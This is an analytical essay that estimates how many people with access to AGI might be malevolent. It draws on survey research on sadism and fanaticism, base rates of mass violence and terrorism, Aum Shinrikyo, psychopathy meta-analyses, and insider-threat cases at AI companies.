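| Does not find it hard to see someone suffer | 7.6% | 3.8% | 11.4% |

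The first two rows show how many people agreed with the statement. The other two statements were worded the opposite way, so those rows show how many people disagreed.

If the 16.7% held for everyone alive, more than 1.3 billion people would want to make somebody suffer. That could be true, because the statement refers only to "some people", and a respondent might have been thinking of a man who murdered children or of an abusive parent. The mention of hell is also hard to interpret. Anyone who takes hell literally would be accepting eternal torment, but a respondent who doesn't believe in it would be accepting nothing, and may just mean "very much". The result therefore shows that one respondent in six would like to hurt somebody, or is willing to say so, but not that they would like to hurt strangers, let alone millions of them.

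The item about punches has a similar weakness. It describes spite precisely, since the respondent accepts some harm to inflict more on someone else, but both harms are small. Many people who would enjoy winning a fight on those terms would be horrified by a war. The two statements about discomfort measure callousness, and fewer people gave callous answers to them than gave hostile answers to the other two. Presumably, some people who would like to make someone suffer find suffering hard to watch in general, which fits revenge better than sadism.

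Participants in Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, rate the statement "I take revenge if I suffer a serious wrong" from 1 to 7. In 2021, a little over 12% chose 5, 6 or 7. The statement is about what people do rather than what they would like, but it doesn't define a serious wrong or revenge, so even refusing to speak to a brother who stole an inheritance would count.

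A person's average over a whole questionnaire is harder to dismiss than one answer. More than two million people have taken a Dark Factor test on the researchers' website, and about 3% of them average 4 or more out of 5. A person could average 4 by agreeing with every dark statement and disagreeing with every kind one. It would be worrying to put someone who answered that way in charge of an AGI, but the score combines callousness, deceit, entitlement and vindictiveness, and most ways of reaching it do not involve a wish for catastrophe.

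### The Need for Chaos

The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux study people who want the social order to collapse. Their paper *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023) reports eight studies of people living in the United States. Participants rated statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". Another statement was about fantasizing that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Of the survey items discussed here, this one comes closest to a wish for human extinction, although it leaves some survivors.

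In a draft that the three researchers circulated in 2018, 24% of American respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground. When they thought about political and social institutions, 40% said they could not help thinking "just let them all burn", and 40% agreed with another item about tearing institutions down and starting over.

The researchers think a need for chaos develops when people who care a lot about status feel that society has pushed them to the margins. Such people hope to rise once the existing order has gone. If so, they want chaos as a means to an end, which makes their answers less alarming as evidence of malevolence. The need for chaos would also be a response to circumstances as much as a fixed trait, so the number of people who have it could change with the economy or an election.

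*Some People Just Want to Watch the World Burn* (Arceneaux et al., 2021) examines the motive more closely, using large representative surveys in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. A statistical method grouped respondents with similar patterns of answers. Some seemed to want destruction in order to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy it for its own sake. The statement about tearing institutions down also appeals to the rebuilders, who might agree with it because they want a new constitution, so the 40% figures are close to useless for counting people who would misuse an AGI. The 24% figure is harder to dismiss, but people also commonly use phrases like "burned to the ground" to say they are very angry.

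In these studies, people with a stronger need for chaos were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, even after the researchers adjusted for party loyalty. But sharing a rumour takes a few seconds and carries almost no risk, so we can't infer much from this result about who would make the effort to cause a disaster.

### Eternal punishment

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contains the most extreme wishes in any of these surveys. David Althaus, Clare Harris and their colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One statement in the survey was that if there were no hell, people ought to make one, so that everyone evil would suffer terribly for eternity. The researchers also asked whether there should be a system that would make "deserving people feel unbearable pain forever" and, separately,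 whether respondents would create it themselves if they could.

The researchers did not rely on these statements alone. They classed a respondent as "consistent and concerning" only if the person met three conditions:

- agreeing with the statement, which meant choosing 5 or more on a seven-point scale;
- choosing "Forever", the last of 11 options, when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain;
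- answering that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so someone who meets the third condition is thinking of far more people than a few dictators.

On the statement about creating hell, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. One of the researchers later reported that in the two countries that lead in AI, about 10–14% of American respondents and 16–19% of Chinese respondents were consistently in favour, depending on the statement. The researcher pointed out that the Chinese rate was higher even though most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Religion may therefore explain less of the wish for eternal punishment than readers might assume from the word "hell".

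These percentages describe the 1,084 people who remained after the researchers excluded nearly two thirds of the sample. Respondents had to pass two attention checks, report having answered with complete honesty, and give a plausible age. On different pages of the survey, they also gave the share of people who deserve extremely happy lives and the share who deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers removed anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%, a threshold that allowed for some arithmetic errors. A stricter set of filters left 748 people and produced similar but somewhat less punitive results.

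The share of respondents excluded varied widely by country, and Pakistan kept the fewest, at only 13%. Even among those who remained, the answers were not very consistent. 51% wanted to create hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% also thought that at least 1% of people deserved it. Pakistan therefore looks almost five times as punitive on the first question alone as on all three together. The samples were also small. If the 1,084 people had been spread evenly over the six countries, each would have had about 180, and a result of 12% would have had a margin of error of nearly five percentage points.

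One reader questioned a table in which a quarter of the Chinese respondents apparently thought that at least 58% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. The reader called this so crazy that there had to be another explanation, such as people answering at random. The researchers replied that the table included people who had failed the attention checks, and that once those people were excluded, the most punitive quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. The reader accepted this but said that such a large drop suggested the Chinese respondents had been less careful than the Americans. If so, the filtered Chinese data probably still contain more noise than the American data, and the gap between the countries may not be real.

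The researchers' main defence was that random answers would rarely satisfy all three conditions. Someone who clicks at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing, a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", and about a 99% chance of putting the slider at 1% or higher, which makes the chance of doing all three just under 4%. So even if every respondent had clicked at random, the survey would have found far fewer "consistent and concerning" people than it did.

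They also reported that the headline results stayed much the same when they put all the excluded people back in. They meant this as reassurance, but it implies that many of the excluded people gave punitive answers with some consistency while paying too little attention to pass the checks. Suppose 12% of the people who passed the filters were "consistent and concerning", and everyone who failed had clicked at random. Putting them back should then have lowered the figure to about 7%. More generally, the researchers suspect that people who hurry through a paid survey may read such a question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" and answer with a very strong boo. Attention checks can't remove those answers, because the respondents do hold the attitude even though they don't support the policy.

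The survey also offers some evidence about motives. The wish to create hell correlated modestly with a measure of sadism (0.25) and with several statements that express fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), such as that society should uphold the respondent's core beliefs whether or not others agree. Most of the variation in this wish is unrelated to sadism, at least as the survey measured it, so the people who would create a hell are mostly not people who would enjoy the suffering in it.

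### How many fanatics are there?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that between 500 million and 1 billion people, or 6–12% of the world population, could count as ideological fanatics. The estimate comes from adding up rough figures for four groups and then allowing for overlap:

- 200–250 million Christian fundamentalists;
- about 400 million radical Muslims;
- 50–400 million extreme ethno-nationalists;
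- 5–50 million radical communists and other left-wing extremists.

The main criterion is support for ideological violence, on the reasoning that people who endorse it usually also have the other parts of fanaticism, certainty and hatred. The total is consistent with independent Gallup surveys from 2008 to 2010, which suggest that about 760 million adults worldwide thought attacks on civilians by individuals or small groups were sometimes justified.

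The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both numbers depend heavily on which views are counted. Surveys by the Pew Research Center in 39 countries imply that around 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam, while around 150 million think that suicide bombing in defence of Islam is often or sometimes justified. Counting only the second group would cut the Muslim figure by more than half. Similarly, in an earlier Gallup poll, 7% of Muslims considered the attacks of 11 September 2001 "completely justified", but about 37% considered them at least partly justified.

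Some of the inputs do not concern violence. The American part of the Christian figure starts from the roughly 20% of adults who agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society. A person could believe that and hope to achieve it by winning elections. The figure for African Christians uses a better question, about violence against civilians in defence of Christianity, but the answers date from 2008 and 2009. The data on ethno-nationalists are so sparse that the top of the range is eight times the bottom.

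A more basic problem is that people can support violence without wanting a catastrophe. Many people who excuse an attack on civilians see it as a desperate act by their own side in a particular war. The essay describes many followers of fanatical movements as ordinary people looking for meaning, and others as conformists or opportunists. The 6–12% is best read as the share of people who might go along with a fanatical leader who controlled an AGI. The essay does not estimate the share who would use an AGI for mass killing on their own initiative, which must be much smaller.

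### What the answers can prove

Careless answers are the easiest source of error to calculate. About 4% of answers in a survey are nonsense, according to a rule of thumb known as Lizardman's constant. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name after a 2013 poll in which 4% of American voters said that lizard people control society.

Suppose that a share *r* of respondents answer at random, that a random answer has a chance *g* of counting as agreement, and that a share *t* of the careful respondents really agree. The survey will then show

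observed share = r × g + (1 − r) × t

On a five-point scale, two of the five answers express agreement, so *g* is 0.4. If 4% of people answer at random, they add 0.04 × 0.4 = 1.6 percentage points, about a tenth of the 16.7% who said they would like to make some people suffer. Solving the equation for *t* gives 15.7%, so the correction makes little difference. Random answers could explain the whole result only if about 42% of the sample had given them.

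Careless answers could account for all of a 1% result. The same 4% of careless people would produce a result of 1.6% even if no careful respondent agreed. If the question counted only "strongly agree", their random answers would still supply 0.8 points, or four fifths of the 1% result.

This is a serious limitation, because people who would use an AGI to cause a catastrophe are probably much rarer than 1%. If they are one in 10,000, a survey question would turn up 160 careless respondents for every real one. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would include proportionally more of both. Surveys of this kind can show that mild or conditional hostility is common, but they can't measure how many people would try to cause a catastrophe.

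Using many questions reduces the problem. Random answers to the D16 average about 3, and only around three random clickers in a thousand would reach an average of 4. Careless answering therefore explains almost none of the 3% who score that high on the Dark Factor website. Joking is a better explanation, because a teenager who wants to see what the worst possible person scores will choose the dark answer every time, however many questions there are. If all of the 4% in the example were jokers who always chose the most shocking answer, they would add 4 points to the 16.7% instead of 1.6 and create false correlations between shocking answers.

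It is also unclear whom the samples represent. People take the test on the Dark Factor website because they are curious about their own dark side or because someone suggested they look into it, which could make the 3% too high or too low. The eternal-punishment survey recruited from companies that pay people to answer questions online, and the choice of company changed who answered. In one company's American sample, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in another's, which was much closer to the national figure.

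Concealment biases survey totals in the opposite direction from jokes and carelessness. Asking respondents' acquaintances only partly solves the problem. Malesza and Kaczmarek (2020) had 266 participants at two German universities collect ratings from people who knew them. Self-ratings and outside ratings correlated at 0.46 for callousness, but only 0.16 for the exploitative and entitled side of narcissism. Uzieblo and colleagues (2022) studied 259 couples who had been together for six years on average, and found that even partners misjudged each other. Women tended to underrate the psychopathic traits of the men they lived with, and were least accurate about manipulation. Concealment probably lowers the totals somewhat in an anonymous survey of the general public, but it could hide nearly everyone of interest in a staff survey at an AI company.

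Survey answers may not reflect preferences that anyone would act on. It is normally reasonable to discount them heavily, because saying that evil people should suffer forever is much easier than making it happen. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that powerful AI could narrow this gap. If an AI carried out whatever a person asked for, causing harm might take no more effort or reflection than filling in a questionnaire. The survey answers would then be a better guide to what people who already control an AGI would do. This argument applies much less to estimates of who would try to get one, because the effort and risk of getting an AGI come before it can carry out any requests.

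## How many people with harmful wishes act on them?

As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet tried to seize an AGI to cause a catastrophe. Any estimate of the attempt rate therefore has to be based on the few people who have attempted mass harm by other means.

### How rare the attempts are

The Violence Project, a research group, keeps a database of public mass shootings in the United States that killed at least four people, excluding gang violence and robberies. It lists about 200 attackers since 1966, or a little over three a year in a population that averaged roughly 270 million. That is about 0.012 attackers per million people per year. Over 50 years of adult life, the rate is about 0.6 per million, or one person in 1.6 million.

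The true rate of attempts must be higher, since some attackers kill fewer people than they meant to and police stop others beforehand. But even a rate ten times as high would be tiny compared with the one in six people who told the Dark Factor researchers they would like to make some people suffer.

Groups that have seriously pursued weapons of mass destruction are rarer still. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: one by the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo, and the anthrax mailed in the United States in 2001. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons. Three cases among the about six billion people alive around 2000 is 0.0005 per million.

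It may be fairer to divide by the number of terrorist groups. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, a Gwern essay cited on LessWrong, mentions a database of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Aum and al-Qaeda would be two of those, or one group in 324. A list that included hoaxes, small poisonings and idle interest would be longer, and some failed attempts have probably escaped notice. The Japanese authorities did not notice Aum's first biological attacks, in 1990, because nobody fell ill.

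### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum is the main case of a group that had money, scientists and a wish to bring about the end of the world. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). By then the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied for a doctorate in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

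The sect started in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should hasten. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions and won hardly any votes. The violence also grew in steps. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members later killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks that each crime made the next one easier and made it harder to leave.

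Aum's biological weapons apparently harmed no one. Its scientists lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing a job rather than reading about it. Fear of detection also hindered the sect's work. It avoided legitimate suppliers who might have been able to trace a purchase, and when police arrested three leaders over a land deal, it expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. Its leaders had short attention spans and also pursued earthquake machines and uranium prospecting. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept.

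Much of this comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. The leaders were recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and some were on death row, so some details may be unreliable.

About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle personally carried out the attacks and assassinations. Others worked in the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for. A dozen out of 10,000 members is 1,200 per million, compared with about 0.1 per million for the whole population of Japan. But the attackers were obeying one man, so the higher figure doesn't measure how often members of such a sect decide to become killers. For an estimate, Aum is closer to a single attempt with many participants.

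Aum's failure suggests that a similar group would struggle to steal and run a frontier model, because that would take patience, secrecy and technical skill, which Aum's leaders mostly lacked. It is less reassuring about someone who already controlled an AGI, since they could ask it for much of the practical knowledge that Aum's scientists were missing.

### Psychopathy and violence

In *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo combined 17 results from ten earlier meta-analyses, covering about 77,000 people. They found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and violence and other dangerous behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.233 to 0.336). Psychopathy therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in dangerousness.

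The correlation corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3. If 10% of people with low psychopathy scores did something violent over some period, we would expect about 25% of people with high scores to do so. The other three quarters of high scorers would not have been violent.

The result is less solid than the number of participants suggests. Gillespie and colleagues rated 21 of the 33 reviews they examined as low in quality, although leaving out the weakest results hardly changed the correlation. The correlation was higher when people rated their own psychopathy (0.335) than when clinicians rated it (0.210), perhaps partly because the same people were also reporting their own aggression. Some measures of psychopathy count past antisocial behaviour, which makes a link with later antisocial behaviour less surprising. It is also unclear how far the traits cause the violence, since early antisocial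 behaviour may itself shape a person's character.

Most importantly, "dangerousness" includes reoffending, breaking prison rules and aggression in laboratory tests. Gillespie and colleagues call for more research even on ordinary homicide, and mass murder is far rarer. If the odds ratio of 3 applied to public mass shootings, only about two in every million Americans with high psychopathy scores would commit one in their lifetime.

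### Do attackers try to do as much harm as they can?

Gwern argues in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* that people with harmful wishes usually don't act on them. Terrorists know of attacks far more damaging than their usual ones but hardly ever carry them out. According to Osama bin Laden, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda $500,000 and the United States at least $500 billion. Yet very few similar attacks followed. Terrorist organisations also spend oddly little on operations, argue about receipts, and fight rival groups with the same aims.

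Terrorist groups also rarely get what they say they want. The political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 well-known terrorist campaigns and found that none achieved its stated policy goals by attacking civilians. Of the 648 groups in the larger database, only 4% obtained their demands. Gwern concludes that people join such groups mainly for comradeship and status. The LessWrong commenter who cited the essays went further and dismissed the danger from malicious people with an AGI.

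The findings about political success don't support that further step, because a group can fail to win concessions and still kill as many people as it can. The inference depends on attackers leaving more damaging options unused, which has other explanations. They may be incompetent or unimaginative. Even professional armies, which have strong reasons to look for effective methods, often prepare to fight the previous war. Aum is also a counterexample, since it sought the most potent poison it could find and kept trying after repeated failures.

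keti had a different answer, in the comments on *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*. Most terrorists want some political change, and with an AGI they could simply impose it and might then stop hurting people. keti was more worried about people who value hurting others for its own sake, about whom the record of terrorism says little.

Such people may not have carried out a huge attack yet because, as keti pointed out, hardly anyone has had the means, except perhaps by tricking the superpowers into a nuclear war. Someone who would end humanity if it took only one command might have no interest in killing twenty strangers and then dying or going to prison, and so never appear in a count of attackers. The absence of huge attacks is therefore good evidence only that very few people will work hard for a partial result.

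One willing person among eight billion may be enough to destroy the world, as keti argued, but only if that person has access to AGI. If 500 people have a realistic chance of controlling an AGI and one person in eight billion would use it to destroy the world, the chance that this person is among the 500 is about one in 16 million. The argument works only if almost everyone can get access, or if the one person is determined enough to work their way into the 500. keti's point about having decades to practise supports the second possibility.

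### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He imagines a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and expects that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which today would mean more than 8,000 people.

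His main argument for this is that there are so many people, and they vary so much, that for any terrible act, some small fraction would choose it. He also points to Aum and al-Qaeda, which would probably have used the weapons they were looking for.

A large population alone doesn't show that the residual exists. If each person had a one in 100 billion chance of being motivated this way, a world of eight billion people would probably contain no such person. The argument assumes that the chance is small but higher than that.

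The number of mass shooters gives some support to Bostrom's guess of one per million. About 0.6 Americans per million commit a public mass shooting at some point in their lives. But many mass shooters have a grudge against a particular school or workplace and might not want to destroy a city, and some people who would destroy a city if it were easy will never commit a shooting. One per million is a reasonable but uncertain guess for a world in which someone could cause mass destruction in an afternoon.

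Bostrom suggests that halving the residual would cut the risk from an easy-to-use weapon by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the number could range from one to thousands depending on the weapon. Halving the residual helps only if the number required falls between the old size and the new one. A factor of two is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if every order of magnitude is about equally likely, the chance of that is 10% for a range of three orders and 5% for a range of six.

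This applies when almost everyone has the means. When only a small group does, such as the staff of one kind of laboratory, Bostrom thinks screening could noticeably reduce the risk. Presumably only a small group would have access to AGI at first, and publishing the model weights could bring it closer to being available to almost everyone.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that experience can push people into the residual, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed list. He proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology account for a significant fraction of its members. His main illustration is from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist whose father was beaten to death by Red Guards invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character isn't evidence of how often this happens, but Aum's history fits the broader point, since people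 who joined a yoga group in the 1980s were releasing nerve gas in 1995. A rate measured in calm times may therefore underestimate the rate in a society in turmoil.

### What can we learn from zero events?

Some people have already had catastrophic means, and if none of them used those means, that puts a limit on how common the willingness can be. Suppose a share *p* of such people would act. The chance that none of *n* people does so is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5%, we can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

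upper bound = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule of three applies naturally to officers who handled nuclear weapons. Bostrom notes that during the Cold War more officers were physically able to launch such weapons than had the authority to do so. None launched one without orders. He gives no headcount, but if there were 10,000 such officers, a number chosen only for illustration, the upper bound on the share who would launch without orders would be 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

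This limits the product of the malevolent share and the attempt rate in the formula to 0.03%. If 1% of the officers were malevolent, at most 3% of those would have been willing to act. For the imaginary AI project with 2,000 insiders, the same limit gives at most 0.6 people who are both malevolent and willing to act.

The bound is therefore not very reassuring. To show that the rate is below Bostrom's one in a million, we would need a group of three million people who had the means to cause a catastrophe, none of whom did, and no such group has ever existed. The bound is even weaker for leaders of nuclear states. If there have been about 100 of them since 1945, the rule gives an upper bound of 3%.

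The comparison with AGI is also imperfect. Armed forces screen and supervise the officers who handle nuclear weapons, and many launch procedures need two people, so one willing officer might have been unable to act. The record would look worse for a group without these safeguards. A selfish person would also gain almost nothing from a nuclear launch and would probably die in the war that followed, while controlling an AGI could make them rich and powerful. Finally, a full nuclear war might have left nobody to do the calculation, so anyone doing it would see a clean record even if the danger had been large.

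People with access to less destructive means have sometimes misused them. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his aircraft in the French Alps and killed all 150 people on board. Airlines also select pilots carefully, but there are far more pilots than launch officers, so even a very low rate of such acts will eventually produce a case.

### Are willing people also able?

An estimate that multiplies the share of people who are willing by the share who are able assumes that the two traits are unrelated. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use an AGI for mass murder and one in 10,000 has the talent to get hold of one. If the traits are independent, about 80 people in the world have both. That number falls to eight if willingness is ten times rarer among the talented, and rises to 800 if it is ten times more common.

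Evidence from mass shooters suggests that the traits tend not to occur in the same person. Someone in the middle of a personal crisis would struggle to spend years gaining an AI company's trust. Aum Shinrikyo had able members and still wasted its advantages.

But most of these examples are people who were caught. If Althaus and Baumann are right that the most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid detection, the known cases make malevolent people look less competent than they are.

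Counts based on prisoners could miss most psychopaths. Gillespie and colleagues cite estimates that about 1% of the general population and 25% of prisoners are psychopaths. At those rates, a country that imprisons 0.5% of its adults would have one in eight of its psychopaths in prison. Some of the rest are presumably harmless, and some may be better at avoiding prison.

People can also be willing to kill without having obviously failed in life. Gwern's essay also describes work by the psychologist Ariel Merari, whose team interviewed the families of 32 of 34 Palestinian suicide bombers. The bombers seem to have been similar to other Palestinians in education and social standing.

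How many people act on harmful wishes probably depends on their motive. Despair and rage are hard to combine with a long, careful career, but a desire to rule is much easier to combine with one and may even motivate it. The need for competence should therefore rule out more of the people who want everyone dead than of those who want to be in charge.

### Does opportunity create intent?

Everything so far concerns people who set out to cause harm. Someone might also join or found an AI company with no bad intentions, then develop them once an AGI is within reach.

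Easier access does not always produce more attempts. According to the magazine Reason (2014), the political scientist David Benson found that transnational terrorist attacks had not become more frequent as internet access spread, even though officials had expected the internet to help terrorists. But Benson counted completed attacks, so his result can't rule out a rise in attempts that police prevented. An AGI could also give people much more than the information they get from the internet.

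The best-known experiment on power is a poor guide to how ordinary people use it. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and stopped after six days because the guards had become cruel. Recordings later showed that the staff had pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study for the BBC without coaching the guards, the guards were uncomfortable with their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. Neither study had enough people to measure how often people abuse power, but together they make it hard to believe that a position of power automatically turns ordinary people into tyrants.

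Experiments with money have found a smaller effect. Althaus and Baumann cite Bendahan and colleagues (2015) to support their claim that malevolent leaders increase corruption. In those experiments, leaders divided money between themselves and their followers, and could take more at the expense of the group as a whole. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice did so more often. Honest people behaved better at first, but having power affected them too. If that holds outside the laboratory, screening out malevolent people would not be enough to prevent abuse.

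A field study of Indian politicians supports the same conclusion. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014) compared candidates who won parliamentary elections with those who came second, and found that the winners' wealth grew three to five percentage points faster per year. Both groups had sought office, so the difference probably comes from holding it. The gap was wider for ministers and in more corrupt states, which suggests that at least some of the money came from abusing the position.

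Taking bribes is far less extreme than mass murder, and no experiment could ethically test whether power leads people to mass murder. The studies do suggest estimating separate attempt rates for people who would first have to seek an AGI and people who already control one. The low rates of mass violence are relevant to the first group, because seeking an AGI would take great effort and risk. People in the second group could start with an abuse as ordinary as keeping a rival out. Rates of corruption are a better guide to how often they would take that first step, but not to how many would go on to cause a catastrophe.

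Even people who seize power illegally do not necessarily use every weapon they find. Bostrom notes that at one point during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. They did not launch a strike, but doing so would not have helped them keep power, whereas using an AGI might have.

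## How much access would a malevolent insider have?

An insider starts much closer to an AGI than anyone else. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what decades of experience with untrustworthy employees can teach about untrustworthy AI systems, lists the advantages that human insiders have over outside attackers. Their employer trusts them, they have legitimate access to valuable things, they understand the security arrangements, and some of them have authority over other people. Few employees have all of these advantages to a high degree, so an estimate should group insiders by what they can access.

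### Four levels of access

- Leaders choose a model's goals and decide who may use it. They may never touch the weights themselves, but they can give orders to people who do.
- Technical staff train the models or run the systems that hold the weights. Some of them could copy a model or change how it behaves, and some work with versions that lack the usual restrictions, for example to test for dangerous abilities.
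- Other employees, in areas such as sales or law, mostly use the same models as customers do. But they are inside the building, can read some internal documents and know the people with better access.
- Contractors and suppliers range from cleaners to the companies that own the data centres.

The last group is larger than it may sound. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* mentions large contracts, mostly for computing, with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Advanced Micro Devices, Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom. Anyone who maintains the machines a model runs on is a kind of insider, although encryption and other controls may stop them from reading the weights. OpenAI has also promised to embed outside safety assessors in the company. They should make misuse easier to notice, but also increase the number of people with unusual access.

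These levels describe what a job officially allows. According to Martin and Mercer, insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. An employee can get promoted, change teams or befriend a colleague who has more access, so a junior position only delays someone patient. This favours the callous but self-controlled person whom Althaus and Baumann consider most dangerous.

Headcounts give an upper limit on the number of employees with access at each company. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which cites the company's stock-market filing. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which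 repeats a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify. Google and Meta publish headcounts for the whole business, which are little help in estimating the size of their AI teams.

At least 82% of Anthropic's employees must have joined in the 21 months before the September count. Managers have had little time to get to know these recent hires, and a company that hires more than 200 people a month will find it hard to look closely at each one.

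Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish how many people can read or copy the weights, or how many can use less restricted models. If 50 people at a company can copy the weights, the most dangerous group of technical staff is about 1% of its workforce, but if 1,000 can, it is about 20%. An estimate of this group's size could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20, and uncertainty about its members' personalities would add further error to any estimate of how many are malevolent.

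### Why team size matters

Suppose a share *p* of some population has a trait, and a team consists of *n* people drawn from it at random. The chance that at least one of them has the trait is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the three rates of psychopathy discussed earlier: 0.27% from the community studies, 1.2% from studies that used a version of the PCL-R, and 4.5% from all instruments together.

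| Team size | At 0.27% | At 1.2% | At 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 11% | 37% |
| 50 | 13% | 45% | 90% |
| 200 | 42% | 91% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

A team of 50 has a 45% chance of including at least one person above the psychopathy cutoff if the rate is 1.2%, and a 90% chance if it is 4.5%. The choice of psychopathy test affects this estimate about as much as whether the team is small or large.

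The chance of an attack is lower than 45% or 90%, because most people above the cutoff would never try to misuse an AGI, and some of those who tried would fail. If 1.2% of people are above the cutoff, a team of 50 contains 0.6 such people on average. If 1% of them would make an attempt, and half of the attempts would succeed, the expected number of successes is 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.003. The attempt and success rates are invented, but any plausible attempt rate would give a result far below 45%.

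The chance that a team includes at least one person above the cutoff is also a poor guide to whether shrinking the team is worthwhile. If 1.2% of people are above the cutoff, cutting a team from 1,000 people to 200 reduces the expected number above it from 12 to 2.4. If each of them is equally likely to attack, this removes four fifths of the danger from that team, but the chance of at least one only falls from almost 100% to 91%.

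Managers choose their staff and people recommend their friends, so real teams are not random samples. If manipulative leaders prefer similar colleagues, fewer teams will include anyone above the cutoff, but some will include several. That would weaken any safeguard that relies on colleagues to watch each other.

### How often do insiders betray their employers?

Spying by people with access to state secrets has the longest record. A research centre of the US Department of Defense counted 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Around four million people have held security clearances in recent years. If the number averaged three million over the whole period, the rate is about one spy per million cleared people per year, or 30 per million over a 30-year career.

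Some of the 209 had no clearance, which inflates this figure, but it also leaves out spies who were never caught. Even if ten spies went undetected for each one caught, only about three in 10,000 cleared people would spy at some point in their career. But governments vet these people, watch them and threaten them with long prison sentences, so AI companies can't assume their own staff would be equally loyal.

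There doesn't seem to be a comparable rate for ordinary industry. Companies usually report the share of their security incidents that involved staff, which nobody can convert into the share of staff who steal. Many also prefer to settle these cases quietly.

In the most serious known case at an AI developer, a San Francisco jury found a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly involved with technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. The files concerned chips and data centres rather than model weights.

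Other cases have been smaller or remain unproven. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model, and it later sued him for eight million yuan, a little over a million dollars. In August 2025 the AI company xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking trade secrets before a move to OpenAI.

In the newest criminal case, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room on about 30 September 2026, roughly two days after someone put it there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Federal authorities arrested an engineer on 9 October and charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. He had worked at the company since July 2025 and had no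 authority to attend meetings in that room. A court later ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

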